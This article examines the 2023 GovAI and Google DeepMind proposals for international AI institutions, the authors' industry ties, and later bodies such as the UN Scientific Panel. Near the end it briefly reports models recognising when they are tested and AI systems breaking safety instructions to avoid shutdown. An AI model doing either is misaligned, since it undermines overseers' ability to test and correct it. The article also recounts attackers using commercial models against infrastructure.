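# International institutions for advanced AI: the 2023 proposals by GovAI and Google DeepMind researchers

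## The 2023 paper, its authors and the calls it answered

An international institution for AI would be a body through which several countries jointly study, regulate or share the technology. In July 2023 eleven researchers, three of them at Google DeepMind, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, an early attempt to work out what such bodies should do. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four: a scientific commission, a standard-setting organisation, a partnership for sharing access to AI and a joint safety laboratory. They used "advanced AI" to mean systems that are highly capable and general purpose. They looked beyond national law for two broad reasons. AI products and their misuse cross borders, so lax rules in one country affect even countries that regulate carefully. And many societies that could benefit greatly from AI lack the computing power, training and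 internet access to use it.

### What international institutions can do

No world government exists to regulate AI, so states that want common rules have to create the institutions for them by agreement. In *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for such bodies, Maas and Villalobos (2023) use "institution" broadly. They include formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, and small secretariats that help states carry out a single treaty, such as the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention. They also include informal groups of states such as the G7 and the G20.

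These bodies have very different powers. Some only study a problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, has scientists assess climate research but does not prescribe policy. Others recommend standards, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission does for food, which countries recognise but the commission cannot enforce. Some certify that countries or firms meet a standard, which has force if others act on the result. Ho and colleagues point to civil aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Inspection is more intrusive because it sends outsiders into a country's own facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to check that nuclear material is not used in weapons. Others arrange purchases or funding. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, negotiates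 bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and the member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, jointly pay for machines that no single university could afford.

One body can hold several of these powers, but all of them depend on states' consent. A state that does not join usually has no obligations to the body.

The members of an intergovernmental body are states, whose delegates make the decisions. A multi-stakeholder body also gives seats to companies, charities and researchers. Governments will probably grant strong legal powers, such as entry for inspectors, only to a body they control. But companies hold most of the leading AI models and much of the expertise. A body that excludes them may not understand what it is regulating, while one that includes them gives firms a say in their own regulation.

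In their April 2023 *Economist* article, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Reuel called for an agency that brought together governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academics, citing the IAEA and ICAO as precedents. In Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a critic dismissed both comparisons as spurious and pointed out that the IAEA is an organisation of governments, not a collection of stakeholders.

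### Who wrote the paper

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is a research organisation that focuses on the threats general-purpose AI may pose to security. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research group, Google Brain.

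Dafoe directed GovAI before heading long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. While in the DeepMind post, he also chaired GovAI's advisory board, according to GovAI's *Conflict of interest* policy. In the policy, GovAI acknowledges that such dual roles need careful attention and asks staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict.

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Dafoe were the three authors at Google DeepMind. Robert Trager gave two affiliations, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and GovAI. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, was also an independent contractor for OpenAI. The remaining five listed only academic affiliations:

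- Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila
- Allison Carnegie, Columbia University
- Rumman Chowdhury, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center
- Margaret Levi, Stanford University
- Duncan Snidal, Nuffield College, Oxford

Trager was the only author to list GovAI as an affiliation. Ho (2023) announced the work on Google DeepMind's website in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*. He called it "our latest paper" and gave the collaborators' affiliations as OpenAI and six universities.

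Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the systems that all four bodies would deal with, and a standard-setting organisation with monitoring powers might supervise both companies. So five of the eleven authors worked for, or under contract to, companies that the proposals would help to govern. The paper still merits serious attention, since it discusses audits, licences and inspections of data centres, any of which could constrain those companies. But the ties deserve some weight wherever the argument depends on what companies would accept. For instance, the proposed safety laboratory would get its models through agreements with leading developers. Ho and colleagues worry that the developers' business interests could make those agreements hard to reach, but they do not discuss a law that would compel access.

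### The calls of spring 2023

One of the calls the paper cites came from Chowdhury, who was also one of its authors. In April 2023 she argued in *Wired* for a global governance body for generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text and images. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI desperately needs global oversight* (2023) quotes her as saying that the disruption it would cause lay "beyond what any individual government is capable of". According to Maas and Villalobos, she proposed that every company that makes or uses generative AI fund the body without conditions, and that the body have the power to issue binding decisions, order changes to a model or halt its use.

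The same month, the investor Ian Hogarth published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*. According to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), he complained that AI companies knew their systems could be highly dangerous but still could not stop racing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists him among the proponents of a "CERN for AI", a large publicly backed research project that several countries would share. His views carried more weight by the summer because he then chaired the British government's taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products.

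The call that drew most on nuclear precedent came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, dated 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful projects. This international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. They proposed that companies first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into law.

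Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted companies and open-source projects to stay free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits. They thought the systems of 2023 posed risks in line with those of other internet technologies, so OpenAI's own products at the time would have fallen outside the agency's remit.

The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior UN officials, issued their statement at the end of May. They also took the IAEA as a model, together with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They proposed that a country or group of countries ask, through the UN General Assembly, for the International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. They also wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits, a point absent from OpenAI's sketch of the agency. A year later Robinson, the group's chair, repeated the call in *Mary Robinson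 reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, observing that the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul remained voluntary.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported the idea of an IAEA-like agency soon after OpenAI's post, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) quotes his remark in June 2023 that the alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it".

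These calls asked for different things. Chowdhury's body would have regulated the generative AI already on the market, which OpenAI's leaders wanted to leave alone. An "IAEA for AI" would restrain other people's projects, while a "CERN for AI" would run its own, so a government could sensibly back either one and oppose the other. In a summary of *International Institutions for Advanced AI* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ho (2023) gave Guterres's and Hogarth's ideas as examples of the discussion that the paper addressed. In his announcement for Google DeepMind, Ho accepted such analogies as a useful start but cautioned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. The paper therefore asks first which benefits and risks need international management, then which tasks those require (it lists eight), and only then which organisations could perform them.

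Work on the paper was under way before most of the public had any interest in the subject. Ho and colleagues thank the participants of two seminars, in September 2022 and June 2023, where they discussed early work. The first took place about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The calls and the paper also came from a small circle of people. OpenAI's post thanks Brundage, and both Brundage and Chowdhury co-authored the paper. The calls and the paper are therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than the number of signatures might suggest.

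### Proposals from 2018 to 2022

Researchers and governments had been proposing international AI bodies for about five years by then. Maas and Villalobos describe most of the main ones.

Several of these calls were modelled on the IPCC. In 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, which later became the Global Partnership on AI. The same year, Nicolas Miailhe argued for a panel of that name, with a large global group of experts to inform governments. In 2019 Luke Kemp and co-authors called for a panel that would produce full assessments every three years, a coordinator for international AI law, and a UN organisation to build AI in the public interest.

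Other proposals dealt with rules. In 2018, Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation, a forum in a neutral host country that would begin with non-binding standards. (Trager and a different group of co-authors reused the name in August 2023 for a body that would certify countries.) In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a coalition to promote emerging technologies in line with democratic values and counter their misuse by authoritarian states.

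Reinmar Nindler's 2019 proposal went furthest on enforcement. His agency would have drafted safety rules for AI research and, in extreme cases, could have relied on force authorised by the UN Security Council. In 2021, Simon Chesterman proposed an agency that drew on the IAEA. Its job was narrower and centred on banning both AI that people could not contain and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

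Proposals for a shared laboratory also predate 2023. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces one call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the *Economist* article two years later. In 2022 Daniel Zhang and colleagues at Stanford suggested a Multilateral AI Research Institute for the United States and its allies. Charlotte Stix preferred a European project with a central headquarters and a network of affiliated laboratories that would do most of the research.

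Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions, including those from 2023, and found most of them vague about the features an institution would need in order to work.

### The four bodies and the authors' disclaimer

The Commission on Frontier AI would be an intergovernmental body in which experts establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The Advanced AI Governance Organization, either intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder, would set standards for advanced systems, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Governments and companies would use the Frontier AI Collaborative to jointly acquire or develop advanced AI and widen access to it, especially for societies that commercial developers serve poorly. The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need for technical work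 on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

Ho and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that their list of functions is incomplete, and added, "nor do we argue that our institutional grouping is the most promising". They left open whether new or existing organisations should take on the roles, and thought that the Commission and the Safety Project might reasonably merge. They also raised a serious doubt about each of the four bodies. For example, politics could distort the Commission's science, and the Collaborative might spread dual-use technology, which can be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. An objection to one of the bodies therefore leaves much of the paper's argument intact. Its more basic claim, that some governance of advanced AI may have to happen above the level of the state, rests on the functions.

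## How the paper derives institutions from problems

Ho and colleagues start from their two reasons for looking beyond national law: unequal access to AI's benefits, and harms that cross borders. They add that countries may not deal with the harms on their own, because each may gain by regulating less than its rivals. They derive four objectives from these problems and match the eight tasks to those objectives.

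### From problems to objectives

A poor country with computers and internet access can still struggle to benefit from AI. Companies may build systems that handle its language badly, or charge prices it cannot pay. To stop imitators, they may also restrict access so tightly that local developers cannot adapt the model. A public effort to supply suitable systems would serve the objective Ho and colleagues call spreading beneficial technology.

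Inconsistent or unsuitable rules can also keep technology out of a country, because developers may decline to export there to avoid the cost of compliance or because they fear misuse or theft. Harmonising regulation is therefore an objective in its own right, and would be useful even if AI were harmless.

Ho and colleagues derive the objective of ensuring safe development and use from the problem of cross-border harm. They cite work in which AI for drug discovery also came up with dangerous chemicals, and they expect AI to help people write potent cyberweapons. They also worry about accidents, since people will be tempted to use more capable systems where failures would do serious harm. They suspect that national regulation "may be ineffective for managing the risks of AI even within states", because people can use a model far from where its developer built it.

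The paper derives the objective of managing geopolitical risk factors from the problem of competition. Two rival states might both be safer if each required its developers to test models before release. But testing takes time, so if only one state requires it, the other's developers get ahead. Each state may therefore decline to require testing, even though both want the rule.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues report in *Global AI governance* (2024) that some industry figures have used talk of an arms race to ask for more funding and less regulation. In September 2026, opponents of a voluntary slowdown in AI development still feared its effect on competition with China, as Lee wrote in *Dark models* (2026). But competition does not prevent all regulation. The EU has prioritised new rules, which Roberts and colleagues note also shape what companies do elsewhere. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, treats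 regulation as a way for countries to protect their interests. Ho and colleagues need to show only that some important states will regulate too little, since one lax state can affect the rest.

### The eight functions

Ho and colleagues call the tasks governance functions and sort them into two families. The first family is science and technology:

- Conduct or support safety research: study dangerous capabilities and unreliability, and find ways to train and release models that reduce them.
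- Build consensus on opportunities and risks: improve international understanding of what AI may do and how to limit the dangers.
- Develop frontier AI: build cutting-edge systems.
- Distribute and enable access: supply such systems, together with the education, infrastructure and support for local business that people need to use them.

The second is international rulemaking and enforcement:

- Set safety norms and standards: write guidelines for how developers build and release AI and how governments regulate it.
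- Support implementation: help countries and companies put the standards into practice.
- Monitor compliance: audit or evaluate, and issue certificates or licences.
- Control inputs: manage or monitor models, computing power, data and other ingredients of dangerous systems.

The table below condenses Ho and colleagues' table, which matches functions to objectives. They list difficulties by institution, so functions that share an institution also share its difficulties.

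| Function | Spreading technology | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Geopolitical risk factors | Institution | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | AI Safety Project | Access to models; diverting talent |
| Build consensus | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commission on Frontier AI | Politicisation; limited science |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative | Dual-use technology; weak infrastructure and education |
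| Distribute access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative | Dual-use technology; weak infrastructure and education |
| Set standards; support implementation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Getting states to join; fast-changing risks; scope |
| Monitor compliance; control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Getting states to join; fast-changing risks; scope |

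Ho and colleagues gave every function at least a "maybe" for safe development and use. Safety research got that single "maybe" and nothing else, which is weak support for a laboratory on the scale of CERN. They thought international research would help if it sped up progress or spread the results more widely, but they did not claim it would do either.

The difference between the last two rows can be explained by how much a state would gain by cheating. When countries want their rules to match so that companies can trade, none gains much by secretly breaking them, so a published standard and some technical help may be enough. But when a country would gain by letting its developers skip safety tests, the others need evidence that it is not doing so.

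The "no" on whether harmonised regulation also depends on monitoring is doubtful. Ho and colleagues expect that future regulations may limit access to powerful AI in jurisdictions with inadequate governance, and someone would then have to check which jurisdictions those are.

Controlling inputs matters most in a future that the paper only sketches. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, many more people could build a dangerous system, and rules for a few large developers would not cover most of them. Controlling inputs has a drawback, however, because they also have many harmless uses.

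The paper's 2023 table listed existing international efforts for only three of the eight functions. The OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) were working on consensus. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, were writing standards. The table's example of controlling inputs was the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to keep certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

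That last example shows a weakness in reasoning from functions, because a function's effect depends a great deal on who performs it and whether the other side has agreed to it. One group of states uses export controls against another. According to Roberts and colleagues, a Chinese delegate complained at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, that the American controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Control of inputs gets a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk, yet in China's view the existing controls made matters worse.

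### A cross-border example

Suppose a company trains a model in state A. Someone in state B uses it over the internet to break into state C's electricity grid and causes a blackout. However good its AI law is, C cannot order the company in A to test or change the model. C could ban the model at home, but that would not stop an attacker abroad. It could prosecute the attacker if B found and handed over the right person.

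A lawsuit would be difficult too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but even this simple case, with one victim and one company, raised questions about which court had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. Blame for a blackout would be harder to divide, because an attacker and perhaps other companies that had adapted the model would also be involved.

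Much of this has already happened. According to *AI in the Breach*, an investigation by the industrial security company Dragos, an attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, against a Mexican water utility in January 2026. The attacker got into the utility's office network but failed to reach the systems that run its equipment. Nobody has identified the attacker, so state B is unknown. In December 2026 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did not name those responsible or announce any arrests.

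Several of the eight functions could have helped C before the blackout:

- Work on consensus might have persuaded A's government that the danger was real.
- Standards could have told the company which hacking abilities to test for and which safeguards to add before release. Help with implementation would have made it easier for A's regulator to apply them.
- Monitoring would have mattered if A had adopted the standards but let its own companies ignore them.
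- Safety research might have produced safeguards that were harder to get around.
- Wider access could have let C's engineers use an equally good model to find and repair weaknesses in the grid. Ho and colleagues suggest this use for the Collaborative's technology.

Controlling inputs would have helped less, because the attacker only needed an account with an existing service. Developing a new model internationally would have helped only if no company would supply C's engineers with a suitable one.

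Almost all of this help depends on A. C suffers the damage, but the standards and monitoring have to apply to the company that made the model, so C gains little by joining the organisation if A stays out. Only access to defensive tools would help C directly.

The example also understates C's power. C cannot govern the model, but it can require its own utilities to protect themselves. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign early that year in which a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a target had better defences. Ho and colleagues allow for this when they say the Governance Organization may be valuable if "unilateral technical defenses are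 not sufficient". Basic defences would probably have been sufficient against this attacker. The argument for international rules depends on more capable models, or more skilled attackers, getting past such defences.

None of the eight functions covers what happens after the blackout, such as tracing the attacker, coordinating repairs or compensating victims. Ho and colleagues call their list incomplete, but this is still a large omission. Tran looks for models in treaties on liability for nuclear accidents and in funds for people injured by vaccines, though rivalry between states would make any such scheme hard to agree on.

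### The four institutions

The paper's four proposals differ in two ways from the analogies people were using in 2023, which were a scientific commission, a standards body, an inspecting agency like the IAEA and a joint project to build AI.

Ho and colleagues put standards and monitoring in the same body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Its checks could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, and only the most intrusive checks resemble the IAEA's.

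Ho and colleagues also separate building AI, which the Frontier AI Collaborative might do, from making it safe, which is the AI Safety Project's job. They use CERN as a precedent for the Safety Project, although in the wider debate a "CERN for AI" could mean a project to build powerful models. Their precedents for the Collaborative include Gavi and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. The paper cites the IAEA separately for its inspections.

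*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still uses this method, pairing each gap with a mechanism and a precedent. It pairs weak enforcement with continuous assessment of states' compliance, citing the IAEA and the World Trade Organization's reviews of national trade policy as precedents.

### From a needed function to a working institution

Ho and colleagues qualify their case for all four bodies. They consider the Commission's aim "worthwhile in most circumstances", but they doubt that a politically representative body could build scientific consensus effectively. They are unsure whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes do. They say "it remains to be seen" whether the Safety Project would be the most effective way to make technical progress.

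These conditions are mostly about whether a body would be useful once it existed, but a useful body may never be created. For geopolitical risk, the rivalry that makes monitoring necessary also makes states reluctant to accept it. Ho and colleagues concede in a footnote that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", though they think the major powers could share an interest in safety.

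Joining also doesn't guarantee action. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. According to Roberts and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of them then worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed, and the others faced no penalty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes from the state of world politics that there is "currently no path" to a strong international arrangement, so the United States should concentrate on domestic governance that other countries could later copy.

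Not every AI problem needs an international answer. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) assessed nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: harm across borders, companies' ability to move to laxer jurisdictions, unequal capacity to govern, and the need for national systems to work together. Trager co-wrote both this paper and the one by Ho and colleagues. Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international cooperation on evaluating models, monitoring incidents and overseeing the companies that supply computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. Ho and colleagues' "control inputs" covers both chips and computing power, so it seems too broad to judge as a single function.

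A gap in the table means that nobody is doing a job, but an existing body might take it on, so the derivation does not require new organisations either. Ho and colleagues leave this choice open, while Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen existing institutions.

Ho and colleagues argue least for their grouping of functions. They say that each group has synergies and precedents, but their own section on combining institutions shows how loose the groups are. They discuss merging the Safety Project with the Commission, and they expect the Collaborative to do safety research too. They think that, with more funding, the Collaborative could "become a world-leading Safety Project". Any of the three bodies could therefore do safety research.

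The choice of whether to combine standards with monitoring matters more. A body that does both can write standards it knows how to check, and ICAO has long worked this way. But *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found from the history of other treaties that a powerful central body usually has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join. A state willing to adopt AI safety standards might stay out of an organisation that could later send inspectors to its data centres.

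Separate bodies have their own drawbacks. Cihon and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which for years encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons even though they are potent greenhouse gases. Ho and colleagues avoid part of the dilemma by making monitoring optional. Their organisation could start with standards and implementation support, and add inspections only if its members later agreed to them.

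## The case for a scientific commission

The Commission on Frontier AI would require less of governments than the other three bodies. Governments would have to let an officially backed group of experts report on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, even when they disliked its findings, but they would not have to admit inspectors, share technology or pay for a laboratory.

### Why shared findings might help

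Experts disagreed about basic questions in 2023. Ho and colleagues cite two texts from that year. A statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while an editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI was already causing harm. An official without technical training had little basis for choosing between them. Ho and colleagues feared that such disagreement would get worse as AI's effects multiplied and would keep states from acting together.

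The disagreement does more harm because governments may need to act early. They usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people, but Ho and colleagues think some AI risks may need international action before they appear. To prepare, states need some common idea of what is coming, and in 2023 they had no widely accepted account even of the paths AI development might take.

Shared findings could also make negotiations easier. In a paper on scientific assessments of AI's risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued from the experience of climate change that a shared, science-based understanding is an important first step towards collective action. (Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, was a core contributor to the Carnegie paper.) In the earlier blackout example, officials in state A who think people exaggerate AI's hacking abilities might listen to respected experts, especially if some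 of those experts came from A.

States without AI companies have the most to gain from a neutral source of information, since otherwise they must rely on the developers or on other governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN set up in 2025, reports that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the technology. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

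The value of a commission depends on whether governments fail to act because they are unsure of the danger or because they would lose too much by acting. If A's officials already believe in the danger but fear falling behind a rival, another report will not help much. Ho and colleagues seem to accept this, since their table gives consensus-building no role in managing geopolitical risk. Still, two rivals have a reason to look for a way out of a race only if they think it is dangerous, so agreement on the facts is probably necessary for a serious safety treaty, though far from sufficient.

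### How the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels work

The IPCC, which dates from 1988, does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses authors from among them. The authors assess the published research and draft long reports, on which outside experts and governments comment. Government delegates then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They can argue over wording, but every change has to be consistent with the full report. Ho and colleagues describe this as a balance between inclusion and scientific rigour.

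The IPCC also aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions would cause and how much it would cost to emit less, but it does not tell governments which target to adopt. Ho and colleagues suggest the same rule for AI.

Line-by-line approval has a large benefit, because a government that has accepted every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. But the process is slow. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke's June 2026 analysis, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

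The biodiversity panel, IPBES, had to draw on ecology, economics and the knowledge of indigenous peoples, which did not share a vocabulary. It therefore began with a conceptual framework that set out how nature, its benefits to people, human institutions and the causes of environmental change relate to one another. Ho and colleagues think a similar document could help an AI commission combine scattered research. The suggestion seems sensible, because even "loss of control" can mean anything from a program ignoring an instruction to the end of human government.

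The ozone panel, formally the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, has the most direct connection to rules. It reports at least every four years to the treaty's members, who use its findings to decide whether to tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. For chemicals the treaty already covers, they can do so without negotiating a new treaty. An AI commission would have no equivalent group to report to, because no treaty limits which AI systems developers may build.

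### Thin science and politics

Ho and colleagues expect two main difficulties. One is that researchers had published relatively little on the risks of advanced AI. By comparison, they note that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. (Those figures are for the 2021 volume on physical science, one of three main volumes in that cycle.) A commission on AI would have far less to summarise, and its subject would change while its members were writing. They suggest that the commission hold conferences and publish research agendas to attract more scientists to the field, and that it recruit people who work at the cutting edge.

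More papers would solve only part of the problem, because much of the evidence belongs to companies. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. A commission that only reviews existing research will have the same gaps in its evidence.

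The other difficulty is politics. Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers who act on states' interests. Ideally, the main decision-making bodies would have broad geographic representation and the working groups would consist mostly of scientists. The researchers warn, however, that representation may reduce scientific quality. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no mature discipline to check their claims against. Thousands of papers can be cited against a delegate who makes a false claim about the climate, but a delegate could find a credible expert for almost any position on the future of AI.

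The tension is greater for AI than for climate because so few countries build the leading systems. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most members of a geographically balanced commission will therefore come from countries where nobody trains such models.

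That matters a lot when the commission judges what the next model may be able to do, but much less when it studies how AI affects people. The UN panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money. A researcher from Kampala would probably understand it better than one from San Francisco.

Given these difficulties, Ho and colleagues suggest that the pace of AI may call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels". Since then, governments have created one body close to that description and another closer to the original proposal, so there is now some evidence on both.

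### The International AI Safety Report

The less formal body came first, in 2023, when the UK led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a report on the safety of advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment). The UK hosted that year's AI Safety Summit and commissioned Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, to lead the work. It also provided a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute (UK government, 2025).

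The report's mandate is to synthesise existing research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. About a hundred experts contributed to each of the full editions, and participating governments nominated members of an advisory panel. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have reviewed drafts. But the chair "has ultimate responsibility" for the text, according to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by DSIT, the British technology ministry. Delegates do not approve the text line by line, so no government can delay publication by objecting to a sentence.

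This arrangement has produced reports quickly. The interim edition came out in May 2024, about six months after the summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the summit in France, and the second in February 2026.

The second edition described models that increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. At a public session that month, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio highlighted the rapid rise of AI agents, which can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, leaving people with less oversight. Five months later, agents being tested at OpenAI had done much of this.

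The report's weakness is that it depends on the British government for its staff and, to an unusual degree, on one scientist, Bengio, for its credibility. In early 2025 the participating countries agreed that Britain would keep running the secretariat until they found a suitable long-term international home for it. A state that distrusts Britain or Bengio has no procedure for influencing the text, and so no strong reason to accept it.

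### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel, has a much broader political base. The General Assembly decided to create it in September 2024, as the UN's advisory body on AI had recommended. Negotiating the terms took almost another year. The Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

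Under the resolution, the Panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It assesses existing research, as the IPCC does, and presents its annual report at a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. It may not deal with military AI, which is a serious gap because military advantage is one of the main reasons states may refuse to restrain development. The resolution also gives the Panel no power to demand information from companies or governments.

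Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The resolution allows no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, and Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 to the Assembly.

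The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. China and the United States account for 90% of the largest AI computers but a tenth of the members. Nationality is only a rough guide to expertise, though, because many researchers work abroad.

The Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

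The objections had little to do with science. The American representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' meeting account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to keep to its core work and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, whose links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, it saw as a potential conflict of interest. China voted in favour and asked the Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a core issue.

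The United States, which has the most leading AI developers, rejected the Panel before it had published anything. A commission might change minds about the evidence, but the United States objected to the UN's authority to discuss AI at all.

As the resolution requires, the members elected one co-chair from a developed country, Bengio of Canada, and one from a developing country, Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio has now co-written the proposal for a commission, chaired the less formal report and co-chaired the formal panel. He is among the most cited scientists in the field and an obvious choice for each role. But because he has helped lead both the report and the panel, their findings are not fully independent when they agree.

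### The July 2026 report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report four months later, on 1 July, which is very quick by IPCC standards. But that report came 21 months after the decision to create the Panel, compared with six months for the International AI Safety Report.

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes rapid progress in AI's abilities and a lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. It cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also covers benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer, and everyday harms, such as deepfake pornography, most of whose targets are women. On the report's web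 page, the Panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

The members say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The 2023 paper makes a similar argument. When the report came out, Bengio applied the dilemma to the gravest risks, saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

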